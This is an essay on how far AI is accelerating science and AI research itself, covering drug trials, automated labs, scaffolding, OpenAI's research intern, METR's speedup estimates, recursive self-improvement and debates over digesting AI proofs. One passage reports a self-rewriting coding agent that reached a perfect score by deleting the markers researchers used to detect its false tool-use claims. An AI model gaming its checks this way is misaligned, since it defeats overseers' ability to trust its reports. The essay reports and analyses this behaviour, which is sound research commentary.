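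One way to reduce the physical work is to choose experiments better. Co-Scientist's list of 2,300 drugs and 34 cancers contains 78,200 possible pairings, and there are more than 2.6 million ways to combine two of the drugs. No laboratory would test them all, so even a modest improvement in choosing could save a lot of work. But human scientists don't choose drugs at random either, so measuring the improvement requires a comparison with experts' choices, and none of the projects so far included one.

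Another way to save time is to run more experiments at once. In Ginkgo's laboratory, most mixtures needed about 20 hours in an incubator, so three rounds would take about two and a half days of incubation if all the plates in each round went in together. The last three rounds took two months. Most of that time must have gone on preparation, queues for equipment and other delays, which more robots and better planning could reduce.

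Running experiments in parallel helps less when each one depends on the last. The six rounds at Ginkgo, for example, could not have happened at the same time. Adding parallel experiments also does not speed up some biological processes. A study of how mice age takes as long with a thousand cages as with ten. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) calls such biological and physical limits perhaps the most fundamental, and notes that automated laboratories organise their work around living cells but do not change how the cells behave.

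Simulation could avoid the wait, and predictions like AlphaFold's have already made some measurements unnecessary. But of the 322 OpenAI protein designs that specialised models had selected as the most promising, 287 showed no binding in the laboratory. Even so, the laboratory needed to make only about nine proteins for each success, far fewer than if it had picked sequences at random. Simulation works best where researchers already have a great deal of data and a good theory. They have neither for a whole human body, so a simulation cannot yet replace a trial.

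These methods work better in some fields than in others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that the speed of progress will depend on how well each field can remove delays in testing, and that theoretical subjects will benefit first. This fits the results of 2026, when AI systems settled famous problems in mathematics but produced only promising candidates in medicine.

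### Rentosertib and the length of drug trials

Drug trials are the hardest case, because the outcome researchers want to measure often takes months or years to appear. If a trial has to show that a drug preserves lung function for a year, each patient has to take it for a year.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Chemists still had to make and test the candidates, and doctors ran the trials. The company says it had a drug candidate about 18 months after choosing the protein.

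An early trial gave encouraging results. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Among patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, the amount of air they could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres, while in the placebo group it fell by 20. But each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to check safety.

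Only a much larger trial can show whether the drug works. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced in *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* that this trial, the third and usually final phase of testing, had begun. The trial's lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years if things go well. The first tests in people began around the start of 2022, so the drug would by then have spent about eight years in human testing.

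The process would take ten or eleven years from the choice of target to approval. If AI had produced the candidate in one day instead of 18 months, the process would have been only about 1.2 times faster.

AI can shorten some parts of a trial. Recruiting patients is often slow, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* mentions software that searches medical records for suitable ones. Suppose a trial spends 18 months recruiting, 12 months treating the last patients and six months analysing the results. If AI halves the time for recruitment and analysis, the trial takes 24 months instead of 36, which is an improvement but far less than a hundredfold speedup. Doctors could shorten the treatment period by measuring an early sign of improvement, such as a change in the blood, but they first have to know that this sign predicts how patients will fare.

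A more promising use of AI would be to make fewer trials fail. Suppose companies start testing 100 new drugs a year and 10% eventually reach patients. If AI raised that to 20%, patients would get 20 new drugs a year instead of 10, although each would take just as long to test. Amdahl's law does not capture this benefit because it measures how long one project takes, not how many succeed.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, 80–90% of the time, better than the historical average. In the second phase, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works, about 40% passed, roughly the same as for other drugs. This evidence is early and the samples were small, especially in the second phase. But if the pattern holds, AI has so far become better at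 designing molecules that people can tolerate than at finding out what causes disease.

This matters for the argument that delaying AI leads to more deaths. AI may save more lives by finding treatments that human researchers would have missed than by speeding up the ones they would have found, but those extra treatments would also need years of testing before they reached patients.

### Tools that nobody planned for

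Automated laboratories are also limited to the equipment that someone decided in advance to include. Scientists often make progress with a tool that nobody would have thought to install. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, by peeling layers off graphite with sticky tape, and won a Nobel Prize for their work on it. The physicist Freeman Dyson attributed about 20 scientific revolutions over five centuries to new tools, and only seven to new concepts.

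The experiments with Robin and GPT-5 contain smaller examples. Robin proposed feeding the retinal cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have made its mixtures cheaper, but Ginkgo's staff could not buy most of them, so the system never tried them. When one ingredient kept settling out of solution, people fixed this by making the liquid more alkaline. None of these problems is difficult, but problems like these are very common, and engineers would have to prepare a robotic laboratory for each one or build a robot that could improvise.

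A fixed set of instruments also limits what a system can detect. The Ginkgo robots measured how brightly each mixture glowed because the experiment was judged by the amount of glowing protein. If one of the 36,000 mixtures had done something unexpected that didn't affect the glow, nobody would have known. Engineers could add more sensors and have the AI look for unexpected results as well as high scores, but no laboratory can measure everything.

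AI systems do not need to own every tool, however. Contract research organisations already run experiments for a fee, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes a future in which agents can order experiments as easily as they now call a computer program. An agent that needed an unusual instrument could pay a human technician to build it. These services would remove much of the practical limit, but this would be weak automation, because the research would still depend on people with practical laboratory skills.

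## How far AI still needs human engineering

Human engineering went into every AI discovery of 2026. Technicians and programmers prepared the robots that carried out GPT-5's protein experiments, and mathematicians wrote the library used in the machine-checked proofs. If each science needs its own preparation, automation will spread only as fast as engineers can do that work. Automation could spread much faster if one general model can serve every science, and faster still if AI systems can do the research that improves them.

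### Building an AI scientist from parts

King thinks machines can already do the separate parts of science and that the remaining problem is to join them. His design would combine a neural network, which learns patterns from examples, with logic, probability, mathematics, causal reasoning, simulation, experimental design, robotics and formal records of the research.

These additions would handle tasks that neural networks perform unreliably. Logic derives exactly what a hypothesis implies, so that experiments test those implications. Probability shows how far each result should shift belief between rival hypotheses. Causal reasoning separates a drug's effects from other differences between patients who take it and those who don't, such as how sick they were to begin with. A formal record lets another laboratory retrace every step.

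Adam shows how much work built-in knowledge can save. Yeast has about 6,000 genes, so pairing every gene with each of the 13 enzymes Adam studied would give about 78,000 hypotheses. Adam's model of yeast and its search for similar genes reduced these to the 20 it tested.

King traces the approach to DENDRAL, whose success persuaded researchers that intelligence requires a large store of carefully organised knowledge as well as general rules of reasoning. But he doesn't think the store has to cover everything. A program working on a scientific problem mainly needs to understand the context of that problem, and can ignore vegetables and politics. (This sits awkwardly with his instinct, in the AIhub interview, that a machine that knew only physics would not be enough.)

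### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI systems is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computing are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

Sutton describes a pattern in which researchers build what they know about a subject into a program, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then progress levels off, and eventually someone does much better with a simpler program that relies on search or learning and far more computing. In speech recognition in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the researchers had wanted their own understanding to be what mattered.

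The explanation is mostly the falling cost of computation. If the cost of a calculation halves every two years, the same budget buys about 1,000 times as many calculations after 20 years. Methods that can use all of this extra computation will overtake those that can't. Sutton therefore advises researchers to build in only general ways of searching and learning, and to let the machine discover the rest.

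In King's own history of the field, for example, programs for biology moved in the 1990s and 2000s from hand-written rules to statistical models trained on genetic data, and King says this shift led to AlphaFold. AlphaFold has since moved further in the same direction. Engineers designed parts of its second version around the geometry of proteins. The third version, from 2024, replaced some of these parts with a more general method and could handle more kinds of molecule.

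However, Sutton's argument applies where computing power limits a program. Experiments have not become cheaper nearly as fast as computing has, so in a laboratory science, knowledge that rules out nearly all of 78,000 hypotheses is useful however cheap computing becomes. But people may not have to write that knowledge by hand, as they did for Adam, because a model that has learned from the literature might narrow the list just as well.

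### Chess without general intelligence

In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion by examining up to 200 million positions a second.

Sutton uses chess as an example of the power of search, but Deep Blue also contained a lot of human knowledge. Its builders designed special chips and a function that scored positions using about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. Later programs needed less human knowledge. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

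Stockfish later returned to the top, which *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) treats as evidence against Sutton. Stockfish is a hybrid of the kind King recommends, combining a search method that programmers have refined for many years with a small neural network added in 2020. But its developers have since deleted the hand-written function for judging positions, because the network did the job better. People still contribute mostly by making the search efficient, and much less through their knowledge of what makes a position good.

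Chess computers show that a machine can far surpass people at a demanding intellectual task without general intelligence, provided the task is narrow. Many scientific problems may be narrow enough. But people chose the game for these programs and its rules were already fixed, whereas research also involves deciding which problems to work on and how to define them.

### Where the human effort goes

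The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that general methods shift the need for human ingenuity elsewhere rather than remove it. Image-recognition networks learned from examples, but people had designed their first layers so that the networks could recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. People also chose each network's structure, labelled its training images and designed chips to run it. Brooks considers it "sleight of hand" to leave out this work.

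Brooks also thinks the approach is wasteful. Datasets can contain billions of examples, while a person might need only a handful. One network for self-driving cars misclassified a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise the colour in different light. Brooks argued that developers would have to supply such knowledge directly or by labelling enormous numbers of images. He also argued that the growing cost of computing was unsustainable.

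Later events have contradicted part of this. In 2020, Google researchers showed that a more general network, with much less built-in knowledge of images, could outperform networks designed for images if it had enough training images. Companies have also kept paying for more computing. But his main point still describes how developers work. People design a model's pretraining, its post-training and its harness, which is the software around the model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the harness lets the model apply it.

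In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a predictor on a very large collection of data.

Both descriptions can be true. The engineering is considerable, but developers can do it once for a model that works in many subjects. This makes science much faster to automate, because building another Adam for every branch of biology would take far longer than giving an existing model another set of tools.

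### How much scaffolding the 2026 results used

Developers call the tools, instructions and division of labour around a model its scaffolding. If Sutton is right, general models with little scaffolding should get the best results. If King is right, systems should do better when people add logic, formal records and specialised tools.

| Result | Model | What people put around it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October mathematics papers | Unreleased OpenAI model | For most results, one agent and one prompt; Lean proofs for 42% |
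| Minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra | Very little |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Unreleased OpenAI model | About 10,000 agents, staff who passed insights between groups, and Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Months of guidance from a mathematician, and Lean |
| Protein binders | GPT-6.2 | Specialised models that supplied sequences and chose candidates |
| Cheaper protein production | GPT-5 | Robots, programs to control them, and software that rejected unworkable designs |
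| Robin's drug for blindness | Several language models | Separate agents for reading and data analysis; people did the experiments |

Language models produced most of the reasoning in every case, as Sutton would have predicted. None of the mathematical results needed a program built for one branch of mathematics. But the two most famous results used much more scaffolding than the others, and nobody has published a comparison of the same model with and without scaffolding on such problems.

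Lean supports King's view, because it is a logical system that people wrote by hand. But models learned to write Lean code much as they learned other programming languages, and they can run the checker as a tool, so Lean did not need to be built into them. King seems right about which abilities a scientist needs, but engineers may not have to design one machine that combines them all, because a general model can do much of the combining.

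His case is stronger outside mathematics. Agents revised their beliefs better once researchers gave them an explicit procedure for recording hypotheses and evidence. Models may learn to do without the procedure, as Stockfish did without its hand-written function. For now, the procedure helps, and so do specialised models like those GPT-6.2 relied on in protein design.

### AI that generates AI

If people have to design the networks, the training and the scaffolding, the next step is to automate the design. The computer scientist Jeff Clune, who later helped to build The AI Scientist, proposed this in *AI-GAs* (2019), short for "AI-generating algorithms". Clune contrasts these algorithms with the "manual" approach, in which researchers discover the pieces of intelligence one by one and leave someone else the huge task of putting them together. King's plan for integration is close to the manual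 approach.

Clune wants an automatic process to search for better network structures, learning algorithms and training environments together. He points out that learned solutions have often replaced hand-designed ones, and that such a process has already worked once, when evolution produced the human brain. But evolution took billions of years and used a whole planet, and nobody knows how much of that effort a faster method could avoid. Clune claims only that either automatic search or hand design might succeed first, and that researchers were neglecting automatic search.

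Two systems from 2025 apply the idea on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, improves computer programs as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any version of the first.
2. The system picks some earlier versions from a database and shows them to Google's Gemini models, which propose changes to the code.
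3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it.
4. The best versions go into the database, along with some that are unusual, so that the search does not get stuck on one approach. Then the cycle repeats.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up some of the code used to train Gemini, reducing total training time by about 1%. This is a modest case of recursive self-improvement, because Gemini models helped make their successors faster to train. If each later round saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

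A team that included Clune built the other system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can prove this about changes to a real coding agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

The software begins with one simple agent. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent studies the record of a task it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and if it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive. It doesn't have to score higher than its parent, because a mediocre version may have better descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of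 real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. The best agent had better tools for viewing and editing files, and it tried several solutions before choosing one.

People chose the tasks and wrote the rules of the archive in advance. The language model inside the agent also stayed fixed, so the system improved only the scaffolding around it. In one experiment, the researchers used the system to reduce cases in which the model falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

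A search of this kind can only be as good as its scoring. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* similarly argues that companies that want to train agents for office work must first define good work so precisely that an agent cannot get a high score by cheating. Writing an evaluator is easy for a multiplication method but hard for a research programme.

### OpenAI's research intern

Work inside an AI company is a more realistic test of whether AI can take over AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether the system qualified. OpenAI's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher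 by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000 worth.

The figure of 3.1 workdays discussed in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) measures how long agents run, not how much they produce, so it does not mean three extra researchers. It comes to about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. An agent might write code in an hour that would take a person a week, or it might spend all night on a mistake that a person would notice at once.

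OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. This measure probably understates planning, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while its code may run to thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

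Longer tasks needed more human help. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. If exactly half of six-hour tasks needed no help, and the need for help arose at a steady rate, only about 6% of tasks that took three eight-hour days would need none. An intern that needs occasional help is still useful, but it is far from a system that could run a laboratory unattended.

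The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents. The evidence that agents have taken over technical support is better. Researchers posted fewer questions in an internal help channel, and one team ended its office hours for people with broken experiments because attendance had fallen. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and to become the main limit on progress.

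### Is AI research speeding up?

More activity does not always mean more progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, mostly because of AI. The estimate comes from an 11-week investigation with about 15 interviews. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not represent all research.

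Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding still surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

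METR's researchers later found signs of faster progress at OpenAI, in data on pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss measures how badly it does:

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

Here N is the number of tokens in the test, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Raschka's example is the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model assigns "chocolate" a probability of 50% after the first three words, that word adds 0.69 to the sum. At 25%, it adds 1.39. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

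OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the geometric average of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct tokens grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

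AI may have caused some of this, but gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem in early 2026 and could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power it already had. The timing fits, because OpenAI's president described a model from around March as two years of research coming together. The published losses can't show whether this explanation is right, because they measure how well each model predicts, not whether people or AI improved it.

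There are also doubts about the measurements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the sample of code was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, which can make losses hard to compare, is unlikely to explain a break in 2026 because OpenAI made it with GPT-4o in 2024.

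The loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 was almost three years newer and much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored higher on a scale of general capability (149 versus 127), largely because of reinforcement learning.

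General measures of capability show no matching break in 2026, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

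### Does computing power set a limit?

A speedup from AI does not necessarily lead to further speedups. Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes 12 months. If each later round takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of rounds would fit into five years, since 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Progress would become extremely fast before physical limits intervened. If each round instead took 110% as long as the one before, because the easy improvements had already been made, progress would slow down even with AI doing all the work.

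Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop in which AI helps improve AI into three stages: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The second stage is the most disputed. Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model, which requires computing power, so even a million automated researchers might achieve little without it.

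Economists often describe such cases with a formula that combines labour L and computing power C into a total effort E:

E = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½C<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

ρ measures how easily computing power and labour can replace each other. The further it is below zero, the more researchers need both. The table shows how research effort changes as AI multiplies labour while computing power stays fixed at 1.

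| Research labour | Hard to replace computing (ρ = −1) | Somewhat easier (ρ = −0.4) | Easier still (ρ close to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.7 | No limit |

Davidson thinks Anthropic's record counts against the most extreme view, on which extra labour barely helps. The pace of progress there roughly doubled although growth in training compute did not speed up. But a doubling is compatible with both the middle and last columns, so we can't tell from it whether progress is limited to five times the old pace or has no limit. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the relationship between labour and computing power with ten years of data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, labour could replace computing power, and in the other, researchers needed both.

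Some ideas also become useful only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in a run with 100,000 times as much computing. If computing power stopped growing, AI researchers might never reach the scale at which such ideas become useful. Davidson guesses that the effect on self-improvement is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and scale changes little in that time. He wants them to publish data that would settle the question.

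Mowshowitz is more alarmed. He writes that simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR considered only the next 12 months and was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. The evidence seems to better support Davidson's view that an explosion has become more likely but is far from inevitable.

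### Fourteen days

AI companies could also choose to keep people in charge of AI research. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI developers to slow down so that work on preventing AI's risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a small experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

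This probably causes a delay of less than 14 days per model, because Anthropic can keep using the previous model in the meantime and loses only the new model's advantage over it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost laughably inadequate. If self-improvement, once it takes off, needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, as he supposes, the six waits would add at most 84 days.

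A rule that restricts work on only the newest AI model may mostly shift research to slightly older ones. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons in August, the computing power it gave to that class of models fell by 59.2% in a week. But it gave other models 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the reduction.

Pachocki proposes that each company agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and publishes Anthropic's loss curve in reply. But he points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which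 has its own alignment problems.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because it would delay the benefits of AI. He started as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases, and moved into AI because he thought it would eventually be the most effective way to find them.

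## Whether results that no one understands are scientific progress

As AI systems need less human engineering, they can produce more results that no person has worked out. Whether such results are scientific progress depends on whether progress is the growth of knowledge or of human understanding. Machines could supply nearly all of the knowledge, but they can't supply the understanding alone, because people still have to grasp how and why a result is true.

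### Knowledge or understanding

Philosophers were arguing about this before AI could prove theorems. In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argued that progress is "precisely the accumulation of scientific knowledge". To know something, a person must at least believe it, have good grounds for the belief, and be right. In *Scientific Progress*, Dellsén replied that science progresses when scientists "grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world".

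The two accounts disagree about a case from 1905, when Einstein explained that tiny particles in water jiggle constantly because water molecules hit them from all sides. Some leading scientists still doubted that molecules existed, and strong evidence for the explanation came only with Jean Perrin's measurements a few years later. Dellsén argues that physicists understood the motion better as soon as they had Einstein's explanation. On Bird's account, most of the progress came with Perrin's measurements, because a belief without good evidence isn't knowledge.

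Knowledge can also grow without understanding. If a team counted every grain of sand on a beach, people would know something new, but the number wouldn't help them explain or predict much else. On Dellsén's account, this is hardly progress. A defender of Bird could call it progress, but of a very unimportant kind.

Dellsén also thinks his account makes better sense of why scientists simplify. Physicists often treat gas molecules as points that take up no space. This is false, so nobody can know it, but it helps people see why squeezing a gas into half the volume doubles its pressure. *Does Scientific Progress Consist in Increasing Knowledge or Understanding?* (Park, 2017) defends Bird against this and Dellsén's other criticisms. One possible defence is that physicists do know that real gases behave approximately as if their molecules were points.

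Neither account divides the work neatly between people and machines. In later work, Bird says that knowledge has to accumulate in the relevant scientific community. If an AI system proved a million theorems and stored them in a database that nobody opened, the community would know nothing new. (Karl Popper would have disagreed, because he thought that the contents of libraries are objective knowledge even if nobody knows them.) So on Bird's account people still have a small role, because they have to read the result and have good reason to trust it.

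In *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén argues that scientific progress requires only that research enable relevant members of society to understand something better. An AI system that found a result and explained it well would meet that condition. His account is therefore a good reason to keep people who learn science, but it doesn't show that they must also do the research.

### A theorem without an explanation

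At first, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis gave mathematicians knowledge with almost no understanding. Levent Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code, which other people checked by computer within a day. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, wrote that although nobody knew how or why, "it seems safe to say that now we know it's true". Kevin Buzzard complained that mathematicians still didn't know why it was true.

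In July, Buzzard had told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea behind it. If someone tells him that 131 × 137 is four million, he can reject the answer without a calculator, because four million is even and the product of two odd numbers is always odd. A calculator would give the correct answer, 17,947, but would not show why the product has to be odd.

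The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further than Buzzard. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. Mathematicians constantly rely on theorems from outside their own specialties, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede admit that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but they think people can trust such proofs because other mathematicians can follow them and find the errors.

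Their point about trust is only partly right. Nobody has to take Alpöge's word for the theorem, since anyone with a suitable computer can run the checkers. But people have to trust the software, and checking the original code by eye was never realistic, because someone who read 500 lines a day would need 93 years to finish.

Their definition of proof also can't settle whether the result is progress. If we accept the definition, nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, but people still had excellent grounds for believing it, and on Bird's account that is what matters for progress. To settle the question, De Toffoli and Duede also need the claim that mathematics exists to give people insight. Many mathematicians would agree with that, but someone who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true would have no reason to.

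Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof can serve its purpose in mathematics without being formally correct, and that formal correctness isn't enough. The history of the four-colour theorem supports the first claim. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later. Heawood then used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are always enough to colour a map, so mathematicians learned something important from an incorrect proof.

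But a human-written proof can also completely fail to establish its conclusion. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument also depended on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. People may learn something from Masullo's draft, as they did from Kempe's proof, but it gave them no new reason to believe the hypothesis.

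### Digesting proofs

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, has a more useful way to describe what is missing. Writing in August, before the Riemann proof, he started from the simple goal of solving as many problems as possible and asked what mathematicians really want from a solution. He ended up with five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
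4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. It becomes part of the standard theory, usually in a better form, and students learn it.

For most of history, these stages went together. A mathematician who solved a famous problem had usually developed a new technique, which others then learned and taught. Credit for being first was therefore a fairly good measure of a mathematician's whole contribution. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once people target it, and thinks AI makes this especially likely because it can produce proofs without the other stages. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs. In his view, a proof that no person can properly explain is "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

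"Incomplete" seems a fairer description than "empty triumph". The Riemann proof passed the second stage within a day, which is enough to count as progress on Bird's view, though Dellsén's view requires at least the third.

Digesting AI-generated results is slow, but probably feasible. If a specialist needed two weeks to digest each of the more than 370 results that OpenAI released in October, one person would need over 14 years for the whole release, and a hundred specialists would need less than two months. Finding people who want to do it is harder. Tao says that dozens of AI-generated proofs were already on sites such as the Erdős problems database, and that in many cases no expert had volunteered to vouch for them. This shortage of volunteers is a good reason to change who gets the credit.

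Tao also thinks a proof can be too easy to read. When people write up a difficult argument, they often slow down at the hard parts, perhaps with an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to concentrate. As a young man, Tao covered a paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, and he eventually learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. AI can remove these signs, making the routine and hard steps look the same.

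Tao also gives a reason for digestion that should matter even to people who only want more theorems. AI systems learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries simplifying and reorganising. If people stop doing this, later systems may have worse material to learn from. But the October release suggests that AI can make some progress without this work, since several of OpenAI's papers built on others in the same release that nobody had yet digested.

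### What a checked result is good for

One argument for counting unexplained results as progress is that people can use them. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". They can now drop the "if" without understanding Alpöge's proof.

One of these results concerns prime numbers. In 1976, the computer scientist Gary Miller found a fast test for whether a number n is prime, but could guarantee its answers only if a generalised form of the hypothesis was true. If it is, the test never needs to try more than

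2 × (ln n)²

values, which is about 106,000 for a number with 100 digits. Alpöge's proof covers the generalised form, so the guarantee now holds. The practical benefit is small, because computer scientists have had another test with an unconditional guarantee since 2002. But other mathematicians can rely on the guarantee in exactly the same way as if they understood where it came from.

An explanation can also come after the result. Alpöge's code was so long partly because it contained a lot of useless material. Natalini (2026) reports in *Ipotesi di Riemann* that within a week, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. About 177,000 lines of the readable version prove known results that were missing from Lean's shared library. Someone reading 500 lines a day could finish the remaining 123,000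 or so in about eight months. Alpöge has also said that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke.

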